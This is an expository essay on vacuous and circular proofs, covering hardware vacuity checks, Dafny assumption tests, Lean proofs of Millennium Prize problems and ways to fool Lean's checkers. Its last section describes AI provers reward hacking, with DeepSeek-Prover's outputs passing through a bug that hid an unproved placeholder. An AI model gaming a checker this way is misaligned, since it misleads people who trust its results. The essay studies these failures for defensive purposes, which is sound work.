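Suppose an engineer assumed that `reset` is always 1 while studying the start-up sequence, and forgot to remove the assumption. The circuit then has a single reachable state, in which `reset` is 1 and the other two signals are 0. That state contains no request, so "if there is a request, it is eventually acknowledged" is true, and the model checker reports a pass. It would also report a pass if the wire carrying `ack` were cut. The circuit also satisfies the opposite requirement, that no request is ever acknowledged.

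Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh studied such vacuous passes at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. In 1997 they reported that, in their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment (the model of the circuit's surroundings). The assumption about `reset` would be a fault in the environment. A request wire that the designer never connected would be a fault in the design, and a requirement that names the wrong signal would be a fault in the specification.

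The 20% is a share of all the specifications, so where some failed, vacuous passes made up more than 20% of all passes. The figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory's experience in the 1990s, and it is weak evidence of the rate in other kinds of verification.

### Changing the formula and checking again

A formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by any other formula and the circuit would still pass. Engineers used to look for vacuous passes by hand, writing extra formulas to confirm that the triggering condition could occur. Beer and his colleagues automated the search and published a fuller account of their method in 2001.

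Nobody can try every replacement, but trying the hardest one is enough, because a circuit that passes with it passes with all of them. In G (request → F ack), the hardest replacement for `ack` is "false", because making `ack` true more often can only make the formula easier to satisfy. The hardest replacement for `request` is "true", because making `request` true more often can only make the formula harder to satisfy.

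Replacing `ack` gives

G (request → F false)

Since "false" never becomes true, a circuit satisfies this formula only if it never has a request. The circuit with `reset` stuck at 1 satisfies it, so its original pass was vacuous. A working controller fails the new formula, and the model checker returns a run that contains a request. Because the original formula holds for the working controller, that request is acknowledged in the run. Beer and his colleagues called such a run an interesting witness, and an engineer can inspect it to see whether the controller behaves as it should.

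Their algorithm handled only a limited class of formulas. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended vacuity detection to CTL*, a much more expressive temporal logic, and asked whether *every* part of a formula affects the result. For the memory controller this takes two extra checks, one for each signal, because a larger part of the formula cannot be irrelevant unless the signals inside it are irrelevant too. The second check replaces `request` with "true", which gives G F ack: acknowledgements never stop coming. A controller that sends an acknowledgement every fourth step, whether or not anyone has asked for data, passes this check. By Kupferman and Vardi's definition, it therefore satisfies the original requirement vacuously. (This is close to what Rushby meant when he called Anselm's proof vacuous because it works with any definition of God.)

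That controller may be what its designers wanted, so checks based on the broader definition flag some passes that are not mistakes. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that some definitions require slow algorithms. Ben-David was one of the four IBM researchers who had earlier written that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, the 2015 paper, makes that claim only for a narrower kind of vacuity, "temporal antecedent failure", which extends the case of the request that never arrives to other temporal formulas. In the experience of Ben-David and colleagues, this kind always indicates a problem, and detecting it adds negligible running time.

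Replacing one occurrence of a signal at a time can also miss the simplest circular formula. If p means "the dose is at most 10", then G (p → p) is true of every pump. Suppose a faulty pump sometimes respects the limit and sometimes exceeds it. Replacing the first p with "true" makes the formula require every dose to respect the limit, and replacing the second p with "false" makes it require every dose to exceed the limit. The pump fails both versions, so each occurrence appears to matter and the check finds nothing wrong. Replacing both occurrences with the same arbitrary signal reveals the circularity, because the formula then passes whatever the signal does.

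According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Arie Gurfinkel and Marsha Chechik extended vacuity beyond single occurrences in 2004. Vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. *Bounded Loops* is about the software that runs AI agents, which often uses a test suite to decide whether an agent has finished a task. The paper reports no equivalent check on whether those tests constrain anything.

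### Five tests of an assumption

Reviewers of programs have similar tests. The table below applies five of them to three versions of the pump controller, all of which Dafny verifies. The first two are the programs shown earlier. The third also sends every request straight to the motor, but assumes only that no request exceeds 10.

| Test | Assumes dose ≤ 10 | Assumes request < 20 and request > 30 | Assumes request ≤ 10 |
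|---|---|---|---|
| Try to prove "false" | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Find one run that meets the assumptions | request 7 | none exists | request 7 |
| Delete an assumption and verify again | proof breaks | proof breaks | proof breaks |
| List the statements that the proof used | the assumption and the assertion, but not the code | the two assumptions, but not the assertion | the assumption, the code and the assertion |
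| Break the code by setting the dose to 400 | still verifies | still verifies | proof breaks |

**Proving "false".** To look for contradictory assumptions, a reviewer can add `assert false` and see whether it verifies. Tomb and Joshi mention that the verification tools Boogie (which Dafny uses internally), Why3 and Frama-C offer this as "smoke testing". Certora's verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on blockchains) can also append `assert false` to each rule the user wants to check, according to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, but the user has to turn this on. By default, according to Certora's *Vacuity*, the tool marks a rule with contradictory requirements as verified.

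Such contradictions can be hard to see by reading. In an example from Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a rule makes a deposit and then a transfer, and is meant to check that the recipient's balance is positive afterwards. It uses the same transaction details for both calls, including the amount of money attached. The deposit aborts if no money is attached, and the transfer aborts if any is. No run completes both calls, so the rule passes without ever checking the balance.

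In the `Find` example, "false" becomes provable only after the call with adjacent positions, so an `assert false` at the top of the method would miss the contradiction. A failure to prove "false" also does not establish that the assumptions are consistent, because the prover may have run out of time.

A single example in which all the assumptions hold shows that they are consistent. Rushby used the natural numbers as such an example for Anselm's axioms. Certora's *Built-in Rules* includes a rule that ends in `satisfy true`, which makes the tool search for an input on which a method finishes normally. If there is none, every rule that calls the method is vacuous. The most likely cause is the tool's loop-unrolling settings.

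Requiring only one run is a weak check, however. An assumption that every request is exactly 7 would also pass, even though it excludes every request that could cause harm. It helps to ask for a particular run, such as one with a request of 25.

**Deleting an assumption.** If the proof fails once an assumption is deleted, the verifier may give a counterexample that shows what the assumption excluded. Without its assumption, the first pump program fails for a request of 11. But needing an assumption is not a sign of a fault in a proof, as all three columns of the table show.

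Deleting an assumption and rerunning the proof reveals more when the proof still succeeds. Dafny's documentation includes a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range. A precondition requires the array to be sorted, and Dafny verifies the method. Dafny also verifies it without the precondition, because it proves only that the search never reads outside the array, which is true for unsorted arrays too. A reader who saw the precondition could easily think Dafny had proved that the search finds the right value.

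Removing an assumption to see whether a proof needs it can mislead when another assumption rules out the same values. If a program assumes both `dose <= 10` and `dose < 11`, its proof still passes when a reviewer removes only one of them. A reviewer who finds one assumption unnecessary therefore has to leave it out while testing the next.

**Listing what the proof used.** Deleting assumptions takes a new proof for each, but a single proof can give much of the same information. To prove a claim, Dafny gives an SMT solver the assumptions, the code and the negation of the claim, all written as formulas. The solver searches for values that satisfy every formula, and if there are none, the claim is proved. The solver can then return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. Tomb and Joshi label every statement in the program so that the core shows which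 ones the proof used.

The parts missing from the core show what kind of mistake to look for. If the claim is missing, the assumptions produced a contradiction without it, or the program never reaches that line. If an assumption is missing, the proof did not need it. If a line of code is missing, the specification does not constrain it, or the program never reaches it. In the first pump program, the assumption "dose ≤ 10" and the negated assertion "dose > 10" cannot both be true, so the solver finds a contradiction without using the line `dose := request`. A safety proof about a controller that doesn't use the controller's code is a strong sign of circularity.

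Dafny has offered this analysis since version 4.4, with optional warnings for contradictory and redundant assumptions. Neither warning should appear for the first pump program, because its proof uses both the assumption and the assertion. The unused line of code appears only in a detailed log that developers must request. The analysis adds about 30% to verification time in the Dafny project's own experiments. The cores are not always as small as possible, so the analysis misses some needless assumptions and contradictions. Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice but have not measured it systematically. Even the smallest core describes only one proof, and another proof of the same claim may use different statements.

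For hardware, inductive validity cores extend the idea to model checking of runs of any length, and can show how much of a design a specification covers.

Mutation testing changes the system and keeps the formula, the reverse of vacuity detection. If a proof still passes after someone sets the dose to 400, it never depended on how the controller computes the dose. Certora recommends mutation testing to users who want to know how much their rules cover, and considers the check with `assert false` a poor measure of that. But each change needs a new proof, so Tomb and Joshi treat cores as the more efficient alternative.

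A proof should still succeed after some changes to the program. If the clamp in the sound version of the pump limited doses to 5 units, the proof that no dose exceeds 10 should still hold. In Dafny's binary search, one could change the returned value to anything and the proof would still succeed. That is acceptable if the developers only wanted to rule out reads beyond the end of the array, but it is a serious gap if they thought they had verified that the search was correct.

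Certora's tool also examines the assertion itself, which can reveal one that is trivially true even without any assumptions. One rule in its documentation, named `something_is_always_transferred`, is meant to check how a transfer changes the receiver's balance. It records the balance before and after, but then compares the later balance with a fresh reading of the same balance, so it asserts only that a number is at most itself. Another check looks at each assertion of the form "if p, then q" and reports it if p is always false, p is always true or q is always true. This is close to what Kupferman and Vardi do with temporal formulas. Certora advises users to start with the basic checks, because the advanced ones can report rules that are correct.

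### An assumption that passes every test

The program in the table's last column passes all five tests. Its assumption is consistent and necessary, and its proof uses the controller's code and fails when that code is broken. But because the controller gives exactly the dose requested, the assumption "no request exceeds 10" is equivalent to the conclusion "no dose exceeds 10", so it begs the question by Rushby's strict test.

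If the pump's keypad cannot send a number above 10, the assumption has independent support, and the proof gives a good reason to trust the pump. If a developer or an AI system added the assumption because the proof failed without it, nobody yet has a reason to believe it. The program text and all five results are the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to examine the keypad.

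## Claimed Lean proofs of famous open problems

A theorem of the form "if H, then the conjecture is true" leaves the conjecture open until someone proves H, however carefully a computer has checked the theorem. An engineer can support an assumption about a pump by examining its keypad, but pure mathematics offers no physical object to examine, so H needs a proof.

Circular verification has become a practical problem because people now announce solutions to famous problems as Lean files. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the mathematician Terence Tao tells people who send him a claimed proof of a conjecture to check it in Lean first. The most prominent targets are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Grigori Perelman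 solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. In August 2026 the company AIX Global Innovations claimed to have solved the other six.

### What AIX's six results prove

AIX Global Innovations' founders, Denise Holt and Denis Ovseyenko, claim in a paper to have proved a Lean theorem for each of six Millennium Prize Problems, with no premises left over. AIX released its Lean package two days later. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who had already criticized the company's earlier work, examined the package and reports in PostQuantum's *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems* that its final results are different declarations from those in the paper, and that AIX's own audit script labels four of them conditional.

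| Problem | Declaration presented as final | What it is, according to Ivezic |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge conjecture | `hodge_kunneth` | a proved fact about two lists |
| Navier–Stokes | `ns_official` | a definition, with no proof |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | `bsd_official` | conditional on `_hL` |
| P versus NP | `P_neq_NP_of_proof_lower_bound` | conditional on `hq`, `hlb` and `bridge` |
| Riemann hypothesis | `riemannHypothesis_of_selfAdjoint_correspondence` | conditional on `hD` and `corr` |
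| Yang–Mills | `yang_mills_gap` | conditional on `hc` and `hid` |

The Hodge entry proves that the convolution of the lists [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1] is [1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1]. Convolution combines two lists in the way that multiplication combines the coefficients of two polynomials, so the entry amounts to

(1 + x + x² + x³)(1 + x + x²) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 3x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵

The six numbers on the right describe the topology of one space. The Hodge conjecture is that for every smooth complex projective variety, a kind of shape defined by polynomial equations, certain topological features come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. The entry's proof is correct and assumes nothing, so it isn't circular, but it proves a different theorem from the Hodge conjecture.

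The Navier–Stokes entry proves nothing. In Lean, an author can define a statement without proving it. For example, the line `def Safe : Prop := ∀ request : Nat, dose request ≤ 10` would compile for any pump, even one that gives 400 units, because it only defines `Safe`.

The conditional entries may assume what they claim to prove. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts that two numbers agree for every elliptic curve over the rationals. One is the curve's rank, which measures how many rational points it has, and the other describes how a function attached to the curve vanishes at 1. According to Ivezic, the package leaves unproved the equality of these two numbers for every curve, which is the conjecture itself. If the premise `_hL` is that equality, the entry is as openly circular as the axiom version of the pump proof. However, Lean programmers usually begin a name with an underscore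 when nothing uses it, and if the theorem never uses `_hL`, it would have to be proving something weaker than the conjecture.

The circularity in the P versus NP entry is harder to see. P ≠ NP means that for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no program can find one quickly. According to Ivezic, the premise `bridge` is that every fast program of the relevant kind can be converted into a refutation (a proof that some formula cannot be satisfied) of limited size. Judging by its name, `hlb` is a lower bound that rules out refutations that small. A fast program would then yield a refutation that cannot exist, so there is no fast program, and P ≠ NP.

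If P ≠ NP, there are no fast programs to convert, so `bridge` holds automatically. Given the lower bound, `bridge` is equivalent to the conclusion, and it begs the question by Rushby's strict test. Equivalence alone is not a fault, as the DDH assumption showed. A mathematician could prove `bridge` by describing how to carry out the conversion, which would be a real advance. But AIX attributes the premise to a proprietary quantum computation, and the package contains no proof of it.

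The Riemann entry seems to follow an idea usually credited to David Hilbert and George Pólya. The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. A self-adjoint operator has only real eigenvalues, so if we could write every nontrivial zero as 1/2 + iE, with E an eigenvalue of one such operator, every E would be real and every nontrivial zero would have real part 1/2. The proof assumes this correspondence between zeros and eigenvalues as the premise `corr`.

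If this premise allows any self-adjoint operator, it is also equivalent to the conclusion. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the numbers E are all real, and an infinite matrix with them along its diagonal is a self-adjoint operator with exactly those eigenvalues. Hilbert and Pólya's idea therefore helps only if someone defines the operator without using the zeros and then proves that its eigenvalues match the numbers E. In AIX's package, this match is a premise. Ivezic names the Yang–Mills premises without stating them in full, so it is harder to tell what that entry assumes.

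He also found three theorems, named for Navier–Stokes, Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer, that are identical except for their names. Each takes the same property D from AIX's definitions and states that if D(n) always implies D(n+1), then D(n) holds for every n. Because the three statements are the same, they cannot faithfully express three unrelated conjectures.

The theorem has the form of ordinary induction. Its premise, "D(n) always implies D(n+1)", follows immediately from the conclusion, as the step does in every proof by induction, including the one about the two counters that never pass 10. An engineer could prove the step for the counters by reading the code of A and B, but AIX left its step as a premise.

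### A record that contains its own conclusion

AIX stressed that Lean's axiom report lists no axioms of the company's own and no `sorryAx`, which appears when an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Ivezic accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because an axiom report does not list the premises in a theorem's statement. By the deduction theorem, an author can keep any assumption out of the report by moving it into the statement.

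A premise is still fairly easy to see when it stands in brackets after the theorem's name. An author can make it much less visible by packing it into a record, a bundle of named fields that Lean calls a structure:

```lean
structure Pump where
  dose : Nat → Nat
  limit : ∀ request : Nat, dose request ≤ 10

theorem pump_safe (p : Pump) (request : Nat) : p.dose request ≤ 10 :=
  p.limit request
```

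The first field of `Pump`, `dose`, is a function from requests to doses. The second, `limit`, is a proof that no dose exceeds 10. The theorem `pump_safe` appears to state that every pump is safe, and its proof simply returns the second field. `#print axioms pump_safe` correctly reports that the theorem depends on no axioms. The theorem means "every pump that never gives more than 10 units never gives more than 10 units", but a reader has to look up the definition of `Pump` to see this, and in a large project that definition may be in another file.

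Records like this are not a fault in themselves. Mathematicians define a group as a record whose fields include the associative law, prove theorems about all groups, and then prove the law separately for each group to which they want to apply those theorems. The remedy for the pump is the same. Someone has to construct an actual instance of the record:

```lean
def clampPump : Pump where
  dose := fun request => min request 10
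  limit := fun request => Nat.min_le_right request 10
```

Lean accepts this because the last line proves the bound for this particular `dose`. A developer whose controller passes every request unchanged to the motor would have to fill in `limit` with a proof that every whole number is at most 10, which is false. Lean would accept `sorry` or a declared axiom there, but the axiom report for `pump_safe` applied to that pump would then list it, so constructing the instance exposes the assumption.

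The instance must also match the object the claim is about. A pump that always gives 0 units is an instance of `Pump`, but constructing it proves nothing about the device on a hospital ward. AIX's Riemann entry would need an operator and a proof that its eigenvalues match the zeros of the actual zeta function.

Record fields can also require too little. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, Joseph (2025) presented draft Lean statements of the problems to other Lean users in March 2025 and asked for corrections. His record for a smooth projective variety had a field `is_smooth : Prop`, which Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called "fundamentally wrong". A field of type `Prop` accepts any proposition without a proof, so someone could fill it with "1 + 1 = 3" and obtain a "smooth" variety that need not be smooth. The equivalent for the pump would be `limit : Prop`, which any pump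 could satisfy. The proof of `pump_safe` would then fail, because the field would no longer contain the proof it uses. But a theorem that asserts the *existence* of a smooth variety with some property would become easier to prove than its author intended.

The draft had another weakness that no axiom report could reveal. Its Navier–Stokes statement was that, for a single set of starting conditions, the fluid either stays smooth or breaks down. The official problem is whether *all* permitted starting conditions lead to smooth motion or *some* lead to a breakdown, and Joseph revised his statement to match. But Mario Carneiro and Johan Commelin pointed out that a statement of the form "either all do or some do not" is trivial, because it follows from the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is true or false. Commelin therefore added the condition that a proof has to begin by choosing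 one of the two sides, a requirement that the statement itself cannot express.

A proof by excluded middle would compile, use only Lean's standard axioms, and match the statement that the reviewers had agreed on. One way to avoid this is to treat each side of the disjunction as a separate target. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a listing for a collection of Lean statements of the seven problems, has a column for the propositions that count as a solution to each. The collection claims no proofs.

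### Lean's official checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

| Check | What it rules out | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks beside the theorem | an unfinished proof of this theorem | everything the theorem imports, including its axioms; the meaning of the statement |
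| Axiom report | unfinished proofs further back; extra axioms | the honesty of the imported libraries; the meaning of the statement |
| lean4checker | proofs that bypassed the kernel, and some bugs in Lean's bookkeeping | the absence of cunningly malicious code; the meaning of the statement |
| comparator, with a statement from a trusted source | malicious code, a swapped statement, a bug in only some of the checkers | the trusted statement; Lean's logic; the tool and its sandbox; the absence of a bug that all the checkers share |

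The editor shows check marks when Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision on every proof, has accepted a theorem, but the proof may still rely on a false axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm's engineers got check marks for a few lines that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. They used a function that extracts part of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Lean can accept the result of running a compiled program as an axiom, so the engineers could combine the two answers into a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem followed, as would any other statement.

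The axiom report shows this immediately because it lists an extra axiom for the compiled computation alongside Lean's three standard ones. The proof is vacuous in the sense used for the pump. The kernel worked correctly, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

A determined person can also get around the axiom report. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote Lean code that added a proof of a false statement to Lean's records without the usual kernel check, and the report showed no trace of it. lean4checker catches such tricks by running the stored proofs through the kernel again.

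The comparator tool requires a human reviewer to write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format, has one or more kernels check the export, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. AIX's Riemann entry would fail against a trusted file that states the Riemann hypothesis without premises, because the entry's theorem has two extra premises.

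The pump record could still pass all four checks. If the reviewer writes "for every `Pump`, no dose exceeds 10" and copies the developer's definition of `Pump` into the trusted file, that file will contain the assumption too. Comparator reduces how much text people have to read, but they still have to read every definition in what remains.

Lean users had worried about this before AIX appeared. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (December 2025) warned that amateurs and AI systems would soon submit Lean proofs of famous conjectures and that the community had not agreed on what would count as correct. He asked for clear guidance and for trusted files that state well-known problems. He would not forbid extra axioms, since an author might reasonably assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

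Others in the discussion disagreed about how much good this would do. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, expected that the people most in need of guidance would ignore it and believe their chatbot. Boris Alexeev considered misformalization, a Lean statement that doesn't mean what its author intended, the biggest problem among honest users. Timothy Chow thought famous conjectures were the easier case because many people know how they should be stated, whereas the referee of an ordinary paper has to work out alone whether an obscure lemma matches its Lean version. Elliot Glazer proposed a website where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn whether it compiled and which axioms it used. He noted that many experts had by then scrutinized the Lean statement of that problem.

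### When the checker itself is wrong

All four checks rely on some kernel. In July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a bug in Lean's kernel. (The conjecture is that if we keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding 1, we always reach 1.) Such a bug can let the kernel accept a step that Lean's logic forbids, even when the statement is right and the axiom report is clean. Searching the proof for a suspicious assumption would find nothing, because the failure is in the trusted base and doesn't involve circular premises.

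The bug was one of several. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, after AI models had become very good at finding them. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, discusses whether having one computer check another's work is circular. It would be if the only evidence for a kernel were that it accepts the proofs people hope are true. But kernels also give each other some independent support, because programmers have written them in several languages and an error in one is unlikely to recur in another. By December 2026 a public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries.

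Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof explicitly assumes set theory, which mathematicians have examined for a century.

### Sound Lean proofs of a different theorem

Unlike AIX, OpenAI has published Lean proofs whose validity few people dispute, but it is often harder to tell what they prove. In October 2026 the company released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard assessed the value of that code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In about 38 cases, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that Christer Lech posed in 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title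 could easily assume that it does.

A short statement can also be wrong in a way that most readers would miss. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem in the form "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and discover the mistake.

That observation leads to an argument about much longer statements. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

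This inference is reasonable, although it looks circular because the proof is supposed to rest on the statement. A wrong entry in the list of groups would almost certainly make the statement false, and then Axiom could not have proved it. The inference works only for errors that make a statement too strong. An unwanted premise makes a statement weaker and easier to prove, so AIX's conditional theorems gain no credibility from having proofs.

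OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei, has led to a dispute over which theorem counts. The prize problem asks for a rigorous construction of the theory and a proof that it has a positive mass gap, which roughly means that its lightest possible particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction in October 2026. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, a group of researchers who assessed the Lean submission reported that the construction satisfies the Wightman axioms, which are standard requirements for a quantum field theory. The mass gap remains open.

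In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI misdescribed even the existence part. The official description excludes proofs by compactness, which show that a sequence of approximations has some limit but establish little about it, unless the author also proves properties of the limit such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit holds that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. If the assessors are right about the Wightman axioms, part of his objection loses its force. Lean cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how to read an English sentence. In the 2025 discussion of Joseph's drafts, Buzzard said that, as he understood Thomas Hales, the Yang–Mills problem is not precise enough to formalize.

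### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is to determine whether smooth motion can break down. The official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. According to statements A and B, the motion of a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). According to statements C and D, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

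OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that its system had proved statements C and D of the problem. A group with about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the argument in 88 hours, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17. In the argument, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins faster until its speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

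Statement C asserts that something exists, so this proof resembles `clampPump` more than `pump_safe`. It supplies a particular force and shows that the force has the required properties. The force must be smooth, which rules out the most obvious way to assume the conclusion, building the breakdown in by choosing a force that becomes infinite and makes the speed infinite too. OpenAI describes avoiding such a force as the main technical difficulty, because large terms in the equations have to cancel almost exactly to leave a smooth one.

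The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the write-up and the Lean code are public, so outsiders can look for extra axioms and premises. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community ran the proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. People still debate whether it answers the original question. The result concerns statement C, which has been one of the official alternatives since the start. The force in C is an obvious reason for doubt, because statements A and B concern a fluid without one and the result leaves them undecided. The Clay Institute described the problem on 11 September as "apparently" settled, but in late November MathWorld still listed the result as a proposed solution.

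On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria from Buzzard's post: the statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

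The first criterion was the easiest to meet, because Alpöge did not write the statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where number theorists had vetted it. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only this statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. This comparison would have exposed a hidden premise such as `corr`. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several kernels, including con-leche, accepted it.

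*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate scan of all 175,187 source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors. MathWorld lists the problem as solved, but the Clay Institute lists it, like Navier–Stokes, as "active". The institute's rules require a proof to have been published for at least two years before it considers a prize.

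Nobody can read 17 million lines, so Rubinstein has also begun a human-readable guide to the argument. The second draft, 265 pages long, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Like AIX's entry, the draft derives a famous conclusion from unproved premises. But Rubinstein states the premises in ordinary mathematical terms and presents the draft as an aid to studying a theorem that already has a complete Lean proof.

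## AI provers trained to satisfy a proof checker

The unproved premises of AIX's conditional theorems are visible in the theorem statements. AI systems that write Lean proofs can also leave something unproved, and their training can favour omissions that the checker does not detect.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lean is an attractive scorer because it needs no human graders. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its prover this way. In each round, the model wrote 32 attempted proofs for each of 256 problems. An attempt scored 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not.

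Their training algorithm, GRPO, scores each proof against the other attempts at the same problem. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from the proof's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If Lean accepts 16 of the 32 proofs, each accepted proof scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. If Lean accepts only one, the average is 1/32 and that proof scores √31, or about 5.6. If Lean accepts none, every proof scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

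A gap in the checker therefore does most harm on hard problems. If the checker misses an unproved assumption in one attempt, that attempt may be the only one of the 32 to earn a reward, and training then reinforces it several times more strongly than a valid proof of an easier theorem. The formula depends only on the reward, so it does not distinguish between the two. An earlier stage of DeepSeek's training had the same weakness, because proofs that Lean had verified were added to the examples that the model learned to imitate.

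Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI prover learns to exploit a bug in its proof checker. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, stresses that this requires no devious plan. A system that tries millions of things at random will sometimes find a bug, and training makes it repeat whatever worked.

### A placeholder that Lean did not report

In DeepSeek's tests, the largest version of its prover, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, which are mostly at school level. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on an American university competition. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning. It often used certain library facts about the sizes of finite sets that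 did not appear in the larger model's proofs.

By 5 May 2025, Lean users reading DeepSeek-Prover V2's proofs had found at least three invalid ones, according to *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025). One was for MiniF2F, and two were by the small model for PutnamBench. In each, a standard proof command had left the placeholder `sorry` where part of the proof should have been. Lean normally warns about this, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a second error in the same proof could suppress both the warning and its own error message, so Lean reported no problem.

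A placeholder is an assumption that supplies whatever the proof still lacks. If the rest of the proof has established almost nothing, the placeholder amounts to assuming nearly the whole theorem.

Lean's kernel did not accept these theorems. Lean stopped processing them before adding them to its records, so no later proof could have used them. Kim Morrison therefore classed the fault as a bug in the user interface, not in Lean's logic. But *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025) gave an apparent proof of a false statement for which the editor displayed no error and the automatic build succeeded.

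Lean's documentation ranks lean4checker as a stricter check than the axiom report, but here lean4checker found nothing wrong, because it rechecks the theorems in Lean's records and this one was not there. The axiom report would have exposed the fault by giving an error that the theorem did not exist, rather than by listing the placeholder. An autograder that Rob Lewis had written for marking students' homework did expose it, because it searches the submission for each theorem in a reference file and this one was missing.

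Accounts differ on which versions of Lean had the bug. Morrison found that the error message first appeared in version 4.13.0. Zhu then found a related variant in the version current in May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed it in time for 4.20.0. This is presumably why *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the bug as affecting all versions before 4.20.0.

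Removing the bad MiniF2F proof lowers DeepSeek's score on that benchmark only from 88.9% to 88.5%. The Putnam results were more doubtful. Rute found it especially suspicious that the paper praised the use of facts about set sizes, because that technique could trigger the bug. InfoQ (2025) reports that Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, publicly raised the concern that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". His concern extended well beyond the two Putnam proofs on Rute's list. By then, DeepSeek had sent its proofs to the benchmark's maintainers for checking.

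### Auditing every proof that compiles

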